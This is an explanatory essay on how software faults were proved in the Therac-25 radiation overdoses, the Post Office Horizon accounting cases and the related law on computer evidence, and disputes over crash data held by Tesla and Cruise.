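After the second Tyler accident, Hager took the machine out of service and tried to recreate the fault with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based partly on interviews with hospital physicists, says they retyped the prescription for hours that Friday evening. They eventually got Malfunction 54 and worked out that it appeared only when the entry was corrected quickly. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will, and Moseley, in *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists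 with coding skills*, gives the operator's fast typing some of the credit for reproducing the fault.

AECL's later description of the software explains why speed mattered. The program stored the chosen treatment as a two-part code. One routine used the first part to position the turntable, while another used the second part to set the strength of the beam and then the magnets that steered it. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to check for corrections throughout, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first magnet. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed what the operator had entered, not the machine's actual state.

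Once Hager could produce the fault, he measured the dose. His first result was about 804 rads, but he realised that his own ion chamber had saturated. The same intense beam could make two instruments of this kind read low, so the second was not an independent check on the first. He extended the range of his measurements and found a dose of over 4,000 rads.

An AECL engineer phoned the next day and said he could not reproduce the fault. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. The company measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam. One of its engineers said the frying sound the patient had heard was the ion chambers, the machine's radiation detectors, saturating and failing.

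No one knows exactly how much radiation each patient received. The simulated dose varied greatly between clinics because the software started different machines at very different pulse rates. Reproducing the Tyler accidents showed how they had happened and that the dose could be lethal, but it did not establish the precise dose either man received.

Reproducing the overdose persuaded AECL when complaints had not, because the complaints had other possible explanations. The patient might have misjudged a sensation, the hospital might have had an electrical fault, or the burn might have been a reaction to treatment. None of these could explain an overdose measured on AECL's own machine with no patient in the room. Hager's instructions also explained why AECL's earlier tests had failed. On 15 April, four days after the second accident, AECL reported it to the FDA and wrote to hospitals, telling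 them to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The letter did not mention the danger to patients, and the FDA ordered AECL to write again.

Reproducing a fault does not prove that it caused an accident, but the link at Tyler was unusually strong because the same operator made the same correction and saw the same error message in both accidents and in the reproduction. Independent support came from Chicago, where the physicist Frank Borger was using the older Therac-20 to train students. The machine often blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers when a new class started, then worked normally for months. Borger found that certain unusual sequences of corrections caused this, and traced the problem to the same software error. The Therac-20's protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on, so the only sign of the error had been blown fuses.

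### Burns on both sides of the body

Months before the Tyler accidents, an injured patient gave good evidence of an overdose. On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman was receiving electron treatment near her collarbone at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia. When the beam came on, she felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. Her skin felt warm but had no mark.

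Patients normally feel nothing during such a treatment, according to Rose, so sudden heat as the beam came on was strong evidence that something had gone wrong. But only the patient had felt it, and the clinic had disabled the feature that printed a record of each treatment.

A red patch developed on her chest, and about two weeks later the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching one on her back. He told her it looked like the exit point of an electron beam. Her cancer or an ordinary skin reaction might explain one red patch, but hardly two in line with the beam. Still later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, and did not believe less than 8,000 could have caused the injury. The burns showed where the beam had gone and roughly how strong it had been, but not how the machine had produced it.

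The burns also took time to develop. In the meantime, her doctors attributed the redness to her disease or to normal treatment and sent her back for more sessions on the same machine. The clinic's head of radiation oncology later explained that they had never seen an overdose of that size. *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, a review of such cases, lists observing and following up patients' reactions among the lessons of the Therac-25.

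Before he saw the second mark, Still had asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, its engineers told him that it could not. He also tried to recreate the accident by firing the beam into water and air, but the machine shut off whenever he changed a setting. He did not know about the effect of typing speed. Nobody has established whether the same software error caused the Marietta accident.

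### Stripes on the skin at Yakima

In December 1985, a woman being treated at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State developed parallel red stripes on her right hip. Staff ruled out chemotherapy as the cause because it should have affected other treated areas and would not have left stripes. When they learned that she slept on a heating pad, they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes.

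The slots in the machine's blocking trays, which sat in the path of the beam, could have produced the stripes. But by the time staff decided that the reaction was abnormal, the hospital had discarded the trays, and nobody could recreate their arrangement. The staff wrote to AECL, which replied that neither a malfunction of the Therac-25 nor an operator error could have caused the damage. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

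On 17 January 1987 the same hospital treated a man who was due to receive 86 rads. The operator first made two small exposures, totalling 7 rads, on a film under the patient. He then moved the turntable to the light position to check the alignment, but forgot to remove the film. When he turned on the beam for the main treatment, the console showed no dose and the machine paused after five or six seconds. He pressed "P", and it paused again. The patient reported a burning feeling in his chest, but the console still showed only the 7 rads from the film exposures. Four days later the redness on his skin had turned into stripes that matched the slots in the blocking tray.

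The hospital physicist exposed another film twice, with X-ray settings and the turntable in the light position, and the result appeared to match the film forgotten under the patient. This was good evidence that the turntable had been in the light position during the accident, which the dose display could not show, but it did not explain how the beam had come on.

Investigators could not reproduce this fault, but AECL found a likely cause by reading the software. A counter went up by one each time the program ran its set-up routine, and the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. If the timing of each press was random, a tester who tried 100 times would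 have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Failing to reproduce the fault was therefore weak evidence that the machine was safe.

After the second accident, staff again examined the woman injured in the first and found a chronic ulcer and dead tissue under her skin. They concluded that she had received an overdose too. Her injury was milder and had developed more slowly, so they thought her overdose had been much smaller.

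### Why AECL thought an overdose was impossible

AECL had a 1983 safety analysis to support its confidence. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and of its selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. The analysis gave no justification for either figure, and it explicitly excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. If a programming error was the cause of a patient's complaint, the analysis was therefore not evidence against it.

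AECL based its next argument on the Hamilton accident of July 1985. The machine had stopped five times, showing "no dose" each time, and the patient had complained of a burning, tingling shock in her hip. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the system and told hospitals that it was now at least 100,000 times safer. But in its report to the FDA, the company admitted that it could not be sure of the cause. The figure could apply only to the faults AECL had fixed, and Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably the cause. The Yakima physicist later wrote that the safety claim was why staff had not believed their first patient had been overdosed.

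AECL also wrote to Yakima in February 1986 that apparently no other patient had suffered similar damage. Rose suggests that the letter may have referred only to the stripes. But according to Hager, AECL staff told him a month later that they knew of no overexposures at all. By then the company had dealt with the Hamilton injury, and the Marietta patient had sued it in November 1985. AECL's quality assurance manager said the company received the lawsuit in March 1986, the same month Hager spoke with its staff.

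Even if AECL had believed there were no other cases, that belief would have been poor evidence of safety. US law did not then require hospitals to report injuries to manufacturers, and a government study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Reports were not always welcome, either. Still told Rose that after he alerted colleagues and a professional body to the Marietta burn, AECL telephoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

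AECL's best evidence was that the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. This showed that overdoses were rare, but not that they were impossible. The company later told Rose that it had responded quickly and that the 1993 account was inaccurate in places, but would not say where. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, so her judgements of AECL call for some caution, but the dates of the injuries and AECL's letters do not depend on them.

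After AECL modified the machines in 1987, the Yakima physicist and a company representative tried to cause an overdose. They fired the beam into hard plastic, disconnected the safety devices one by one, restored the cursor-up key and reloaded the old software. A new monitor, which measured each pulse of radiation separately, still shut the machine down.

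## Post Office branch accounts and the Horizon software

Burns on patients' skin eventually proved that the Therac-25's dose display was wrong. Horizon, the accounting software used in UK post offices, was sometimes wrong too, but when its figures did not match the cash in the drawer, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster responsible. Sub-postmasters run branches under contract to the Post Office, and from late 1999 they had to use Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu maintained. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters were prosecuted, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself, and 236 went to prison. Others lost their contracts or paid for shortfalls they could not explain.

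A group of 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court examined whether Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The judge went through the alleged faults one by one in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019).

### How Horizon calculated a shortfall

Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, because it could not measure the cash directly. It started from an agreed count, added the cash that staff recorded as coming in and subtracted the cash they recorded as going out. The sub-postmaster then counted the real cash and compared the total with Horizon's figure.

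Suppose a branch starts with £5,000, takes £2,000 from customers, pays out £3,000 and receives a delivery of £4,000. Horizon shows that the branch should hold £8,000. If the sub-postmaster counts £7,800, the shortfall is £200. An assistant may have stolen the money, or given a customer £200 too much. A clerk may have entered a £100 deposit as £300. Or the software may have recorded a £200 deposit twice. The screen shows the same shortfall in each case, so nobody can tell from the figure alone which of these happened.

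Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert at the trial, relied partly on double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction changes two lists by equal and opposite amounts. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock goes down by the same amount. If a mistake affects only one list, the books don't balance, and a bookkeeper can find it from the records alone. But if the software records a whole transaction twice, both lists change twice and the books still balance. Worden explained that any accounting system needs an occasional check against the physical cash and stock.

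### One delivery recorded four times

Some remote places have a post office for only half a day a week, in a van or a village hall. The sub-postmaster of a larger branch runs these "outreach" branches and sends them cash in pouches, each with its own barcode. In October 2015 the sub-postmaster at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 to an outreach branch, but Horizon recorded £32,000.

The fault began when Horizon automatically logged a user out. The log-out program failed to close the log-on program properly, leaving it on a list of unfinished tasks. When the user logged back in and entered a cash delivery, Horizon treated the delivery as unfinished too because the list was not empty. The delivery screen stayed open with the "enter" key still active. Each further press recorded the same delivery again and printed another receipt, and the user at Dalmellington pressed the key three more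 times.

Fraser writes at one point that Horizon recorded the £32,000 as leaving the main branch. But the screen was for deliveries, and the later corrections reversed duplicate receipts of cash, so the false entries were most likely at the receiving end. If the outreach branch had already held £1,000, its accounts would have looked like this:

| | Cash in the branch | Cash according to Horizon |
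|---|---|---|
| Before the delivery | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Delivery | £8,000 | 4 × £8,000 = £32,000 |
| After the delivery | £9,000 | £33,000 |

The branch would have appeared to be £24,000 short with no money missing.

A pouch can arrive only once, so if its number appears four times in the log, at least three of the entries are false. Fujitsu later searched its files for repeated pouch numbers to find other cases. The receipts are useful too, because the sub-postmaster keeps them. In a similar fault in 2010, Horizon recorded a pouch twice, which left a branch £80 short, and printed two identical slips. After another double entry that year, Fujitsu told the Post Office in a report to ask the sub-postmaster whether there were two slips with the same pouch number.

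The sender's record is the best evidence of how much cash was sent to a branch. Most branches got their cash from a Post Office cash centre, where staff recorded the amount before the branch entered anything. At Dalmellington the sender was the sub-postmaster's own main branch, which also used Horizon, so its entry was a less independent check.

None of these records shows why the delivery was entered more than once. The Post Office's barrister suggested at the trial that an outsider could not tell this fault apart from a clerk accidentally entering a delivery twice. Fraser thought this helped the sub-postmasters, because people could mistake the fault for human error. A repeated pouch number is still good evidence against theft, whether a person or the software repeated it.

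Fujitsu's search found 112 possible cases over about six years. According to the *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden*, they affected 88 branches, some of them five times. Of the 112 cases, 65 were in the year to January 2011, between 6 and 9 were in each of the next four years, and 16 were in 2015. Fraser gives the total before 2015 as 93, but his yearly figures add up to 96. Fujitsu's specialist support team had received only one call about the fault, in 2015.

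In 108 of the cases, either the Post Office had corrected the accounts at the time or the sub-postmaster had reversed the extra entry. Two of the other four, for £25,000 and £2,500, were at branches with no outreach service. The Post Office concluded that these were separate pouches from a small batch with repeated barcodes, partly because neither branch had complained. Fraser noted that nobody seemed to have asked them. An audit about five months after the £2,500 entry found that branch only £350.55 short. This is better evidence than the lack of complaints, although the sub-postmaster could have made up a larger shortfall with their own money. Fraser found no evidence that this fault had ultimately cost any sub-postmaster money.

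Correcting the accounts did not lead anyone to the cause. The fault was in the software from 2010, but neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office recognised it until late 2015.

Other faults were harder to check from outside. The Callendar Square fault, which Fraser found had affected branches from 2000 to 2010, could duplicate the record of a cash transfer between two tills or other "stock units" in the same branch. Such a transfer has no outside sender or delivery pouch, so the sub-postmaster's only evidence might be the cash and a memory of having moved it once.

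### How the trial tested the software

The Post Office argued that Horizon systems "were and are robust" and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls, according to the main judgment (published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026). It also counterclaimed against the sub-postmasters, including for fraud.

The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, searched Fujitsu's internal records for faults in Horizon. These records included tickets for individual incidents and a "known error log", which told support staff how to deal with recurring problems. A trial document attacking his evidence, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, says he reviewed more than 6,000 documents, identified 22 bugs and said 21 of them had affected branch finances. It also says he ignored the safeguards that would have corrected the accounts.

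Worden focused on those safeguards. He pointed out that Horizon mostly did simple arithmetic and was probably no more complex than the systems of large banks. Automatic reports checked for discrepancies, and Post Office staff sent branches "transaction corrections" to fix them. He thought an error that was later corrected had only a "transient" effect. Even Coyne agreed in cross-examination that the current Horizon system was "relatively robust".

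Fraser rejected the Post Office's case for the earlier versions of Horizon. He reasoned that if somebody had to correct a branch's accounts later, the accounts had been wrong in the meantime. The corrections also came from outside Horizon, so they could not show that the software had worked. The automatic reports also caught less than the Post Office claimed. The Post Office said the reports had caught a 2007 fault in recording cash leaving branches, but Fujitsu's monthly review showed 526 help desk calls about it.

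Another weakness in the Post Office's argument was that Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce more than 2,000 wrong entries a year. Prosecutors pursued branches with shortfalls, where wrong entries were more likely to be found than in a random sample. Worden estimated that mistaken transaction corrections cost branches at most £2 a month on average. Across roughly 12,000 branches, that could be £288,000 a year, and the average does not show whether the cost was spread evenly or fell on a few people.

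Shortfalls also had many innocent causes. According to Worden, the Post Office used its process for correcting cash-delivery errors 20,000 times a year, or more than once per branch. He gave this figure as evidence that the process worked, but it also shows how often delivery records needed checking.

Sub-postmasters testified about particular incidents, which the court could compare with Fujitsu's records. A Mr Tank described a problem with a £195 transaction in December 2011. Fujitsu's ticket showed that Horizon had authorised a transaction but failed to record it, even after repeated attempts. The engineer wrote that the customer's account should be correct but that the branch would be short if the transaction was a withdrawal. Here the log omitted an event, whereas in the Dalmellington fault it repeated one. The Post Office denied that failures of this kind were bugs, but Fraser accepted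 Mr Tank's evidence, which Fujitsu's records had supported years before the trial.

The court also considered whether people outside a branch could change its data, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. In one case in 2010, Fujitsu inserted a correction directly into a branch's accounts to repair the effects of a bug. An entry in those accounts was therefore not necessarily made by anyone at the branch. To prove who had made an entry, an investigator would need a complete record of Fujitsu's changes as well as the branch's log.

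The court ruled for the sub-postmasters, as their barristers explain in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020). Fraser called the Post Office's position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat", and Marshall quotes the remark at the head of *Denialism* (2020), a polemic about the case.

### Checking Horizon against itself

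When a sub-postmaster disputed a figure, the Post Office could look it up in Credence, a store of management data. The Post Office told the court that this data was sufficient. But Credence got its branch figures from Horizon and measured nothing itself, so a wrong figure from Horizon would appear in both. The hospital physicist's ion chamber at Tyler was at least a separate instrument, although it had at first read too low for the same reason as the Therac-25's own chambers.

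One fault affected branches' "suspense accounts", which held unresolved discrepancies. Horizon failed to delete some temporary records from late 2010 and reused them a year later as if they were current, which gave fourteen branches wrong balances. One had a false loss of £9,799.88 and another a false gain of £3,100. Fraser concluded from a Fujitsu engineer's note that Credence would have been wrong too.

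Horizon's audit trail, a more detailed log of each branch's transactions, would have been a better check in this case. According to the engineer, adding the transactions in the trail to the previous period's balances would have produced the correct figure. This method can expose a mistake in Horizon's calculations, but not a false transaction. At Dalmellington, adding up the entries correctly would still have given £32,000. An investigator would have had to notice the repeated pouch number and ask how many pouches had arrived.

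Sending an auditor to count the cash did not solve the problem either. The count was independent of Horizon, but the auditor compared it with a figure produced by Horizon. A second, more careful count would only confirm that the cash and Horizon disagreed, which the sub-postmaster already knew.

### Faults that sub-postmasters were not told about

Sub-postmasters could have challenged Horizon more effectively if they had known what Fujitsu knew. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee, Anne Chambers, wrote that the problem behind the Callendar Square fault "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told sub-postmasters about it. He thought the Post Office should have notified them of the fault and its effects.

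The Post Office did not always pass information on to Fujitsu either. The two branches with the largest suspense account discrepancies reported them in the first year. The Post Office wrote off the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate, and the fault returned a year later. When a branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, engineers found the cause within three days.

Fujitsu also chose not to fix at least one suspected bug. It had affected one branch in 2005, and engineers decided that changing the code was too risky for such a rare problem. That may have been sensible engineering, but it made it more important to disclose the suspected bug to anyone who later relied on the accounts, especially in court.

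### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed criminal courts in England and Wales to accept a computer-produced document as evidence only if somebody proved that the computer had been operating properly and that nobody had misused it. Parliament repealed the section just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the government explains in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025).

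A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the other side may hold the evidence needed to do so. A sub-postmaster on trial in 2006 would have needed something like Chambers's email, but would not have known it existed.

Section 69 might not have prevented the sub-postmasters' convictions, because a Fujitsu witness could have testified that Horizon was operating properly, and a court that had not heard about the known faults might well have believed the witness. The government likewise blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It accepts that changing the presumption could help defendants but says the change would not stop a party from misleading a court. Even so, requiring prosecutors to prove that a system is reliable would give them a reason to look for its faults, instead of leaving the defendant to find them, as the presumption allows.

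The government ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project, proposed shifting the burden of proof to the prosecution. Complex probabilistic systems would get the most scrutiny and regulated, rule-based devices the least. Such a scheme would need care, because a court that judged Horizon by its simple, rule-based arithmetic might have given it too little scrutiny.

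In February 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have required prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" of reliability, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The legal charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). In March its sponsors proposed a version that removed the presumption and left rules of court to set out how computer evidence could be challenged. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, called it "extremely important", but the Lords did not vote on it. Speeches in Hansard show that peers expected the government to act through court procedure rules instead. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked for a fuller review of the presumption.

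On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes on computer output, subject to adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken. According to the minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), the drafts concern compliance with existing evidence law. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on 5 October and contained no such change. The presumption therefore appears to remain in place.

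### The cost of proof and the burden on defendants

The committee's minutes refer to "potentially severe consequences" if every case with computer output required proof that the computer had worked correctly. The government had objected in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Courts would waste much time if prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone that had stored a text message. Kidron replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, the law cannot leave it beyond challenge (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

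Both concerns are reasonable, but they do not apply equally to every kind of computer evidence. A text message often has a second copy on the other person's phone, but in many Horizon cases the software's figure was the main reason to think any money was missing. Courts should expect more from the prosecution when one system's output is both the basis for the accusation and the evidence for it.

The prosecution could disclose the known faults for the relevant period, any changes made to the data from outside the branch, and records of the disputed transactions kept outside Horizon. It would not need to prove that the whole system is free of bugs, which would be impossible for something as large as Horizon. Fujitsu already had an error log, and it found the other possible Dalmellington cases by searching for repeated pouch numbers. Extracting such records takes work, but the organisation that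 holds them can do it far more easily than a defendant who has never seen them.

For some older systems, the records may no longer exist. Before Horizon, some sub-postmasters used Capture, an accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the Horizon victims, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal. He said that when he first raised the issue, the Post Office had no information about the program, and campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. A duty to disclose known faults would have helped those defendants little if nobody had recorded the faults. The court would then need other evidence that money had gone missing, such as a bank deposit or cash delivery that did not match the accounts.

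## Crash data held by the makers of automated cars

Sub-postmasters had trouble challenging Horizon because the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records they needed. People who sue a carmaker after a crash can be in the same position. A car with driver-assistance software may record video, speed, pedal positions and what its sensors detect, and send all of it to the manufacturer, which then holds the best evidence about the crash.

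Crash data held by a car's maker can fail as evidence in three ways. The car may never have recorded the data, just as the flight recorder at Detroit stored nothing while the parking brake was set. The company may have the data but not produce it. Or it may produce the data but leave something important out of its description. An outsider can't easily tell the first case from the second, because in both the company says it has no data. This problem arose in a lawsuit against Tesla over a fatal crash in Florida. In San Francisco, the robotaxi company Cruise had a full recording of its car dragging a pedestrian, but its first account left out the dragging.

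### The crash at Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The collision killed her and seriously injured him.

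After a crash, a Tesla's computer packages the relevant data into what the company calls a snapshot. Electrek (2025) lists the contents as video, messages between the car's components and data from the event data recorder, which stores readings such as speed and braking from around the time of a crash. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car normally compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla, whose system unpacks it, distributes the files across its servers and indexes them. Tesla can then make an "augmented video", which shows what the software detected and where it planned to steer.

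McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes, according to Electrek. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Washington Post) that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

### Why Tesla said it had no snapshot

The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched for the identification numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

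The search did not justify that conclusion, because the package could also be missing from the index if the indexing had failed or somebody had deleted the entry. The car's computer still held a record of the server's confirmation, which could have settled the matter.

The police had come close to finding the snapshot much earlier. About two months after the crash, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, Corporal David Riso, took the wrecked car's touchscreen and Autopilot computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician connected the touchscreen computer to another Tesla, copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. But Tesla withdrew his testimony on this point and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit, which it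 could not have done without power.

### Recovering the data from the car

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Deleting a file usually removes the computer's reference to it but leaves the contents in storage until new data overwrites them. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer, which could have started a software update and destroyed the snapshot. The plaintiffs' technical consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, strongly objected.

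The two sides eventually agreed on how he could get the data. He worked from a forensic copy of the storage, which includes deleted files, so that a mistake could not damage the original. In a Starbucks near Miami airport, within minutes he found crash data that had been marked for deletion, as well as confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

Greentheonly was working for one side, stayed anonymous and did not testify. But Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its own servers all along, so the evidence for this does not depend on his word.

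Nobody could have recovered the data if the computers had been scrapped. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car until they know what happened. Keeping the car may not be enough in future. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

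### Mistake or concealment

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla having had the data all along. Somebody may have deleted the package or its index entry while the unpacked files survived on other servers.

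Tesla said it had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, been careless. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called its handling of the data "clumsy" and told the jury that the company would never have hidden evidence that helped its case. That argument is only partly convincing, because the snapshot also helped the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs had wanted Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour as a penalty, which would have required strong proof of bad faith. In April 2025 she ruled that there was not enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She did find that Tesla had been negligent, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. Tesla's statement that it had no snapshot was wrong, and the plaintiffs could show this only because the police had kept the car's computers.

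### What the data added

McGee had already told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He told police that he had been using cruise control and that he "hit the brakes" as soon as he sat up. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), both sides accepted that McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, overriding the 45 mph limit that cruise control imposed on that road, and that he had not braked before the collision. If he did press the brake, it was probably too late to make a difference.

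McGee could not have known what the car's sensors had detected. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply the emergency brakes. In the augmented video that greentheonly made from the snapshot, the software detects a vehicle about 52 metres away and a pedestrian about 35 metres away. The plaintiffs said radar data in the car's logs showed the Tahoe from more than 107 metres away.

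At 62 mph a car travels nearly 28 metres a second, so it covers 52 metres in less than two seconds. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, that leaves almost no time to brake. At 107 metres, the driver would still have about 65 metres after reacting, and hard braking on a dry road can stop a car from that speed in roughly 50. Automatic emergency braking would not have had to wait for McGee to react.

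A radar reflection from a stationary object does not establish that the software recognised it as something the car was about to hit, or that the car should have stopped. Tesla said its warning and braking systems were designed only for hazards in the car's own lane. Even the plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, had not concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 300 metres away, about 11 seconds before reaching it. Tesla argued from the video that an attentive driver had time to react, while the plaintiffs stressed that the car had detected the danger without warning McGee.

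Even with the log, the court and Tesla gave different accounts of the warnings. According to the court's order, a visual alert 66 seconds before impact warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The order says he received no other alerts before the crash, but elsewhere it describes another visual alert when Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact. The car recorded no cause for the shutdown. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. Both accounts could be nearly right if the other warnings Tesla counted all came just before the cruise control alert, but a reader would need the log to check.

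On 1 August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame and awarded $243 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages. Judge Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, so the award is not a finding that Tesla hid the data. However, she let the plaintiffs argue that the handling showed Tesla knew its system was defective. Tesla says this argument prejudiced the jury.

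Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In September 2026 the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

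### Checking a logged speed

Recovering a log does not prove that its readings are right. The copy on Tesla's servers and the copy in the car came from the same sensors, so a wrong speed would appear in both. Cars commonly calculate speed from how fast the wheels turn, so the figure is too high if the wheels lose grip and spin, and too low if they lock.

Skid marks are one outside check. Investigators can use their length and the road's grip to calculate how much speed the car lost while skidding. This is little use if the driver never braked, and anti-lock brakes may leave only faint marks. Damage is another check, because a faster collision usually crushes more metal. Investigators compare the depth of the damage with crash tests of similar vehicles and measure how far each vehicle moved after the collision. These measurements give a rougher estimate, mainly of how abruptly the speed changed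 on impact.

Investigators can check a driver's story about a call against phone company records, which show when the call began and ended but not whether the driver was looking at the road. The phone company's clock and the car's clock may disagree by several seconds, enough to make a call that ended before a crash appear to have ended after it, or the reverse. Investigators therefore need an event that appears in both records, or some other way to align them.

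Video from a nearby building can give a direct measurement of speed. Suppose a car's log says 62 mph, and a security camera shows the car passing two lamp posts that investigators later measure as 25 metres apart. The camera takes 30 pictures a second, and the car needs 27 pictures to get from one post to the other:

- Time: 27 ÷ 30 = 0.9 seconds
- Speed: 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.8 metres a second, or about 62 mph

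Miscounting by one picture would change the calculated speed to about 60 or 65 mph, so the video supports the log but is too imprecise to reveal an error of 1 or 2 mph. If the car had covered the distance in 36 pictures, the calculated speed would have been about 47 mph, and either the log or the video timing would be wrong. Investigators should also test the camera's real picture rate, because some security cameras skip pictures. A counting error matters less over a longer distance, provided the car keeps a steady speed.

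The distance and the time must come from a source other than the log being tested. Tesla says in its motion that McGee overrode cruise control for at least 20 seconds before the crash, "over one third of a mile at McGee's excessive speed". A car at 62 mph covers 0.34 miles in 20 seconds, so the figures agree, but they would have to agree if Tesla's lawyers calculated the distance from the logged speed.

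### The missing seconds in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres underneath it. Cruise later said in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, which made the car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

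The car's cameras recorded all of this. Cruise's first public account blamed the other driver and said its car had braked hard, but did not mention the dragging. The next day, Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

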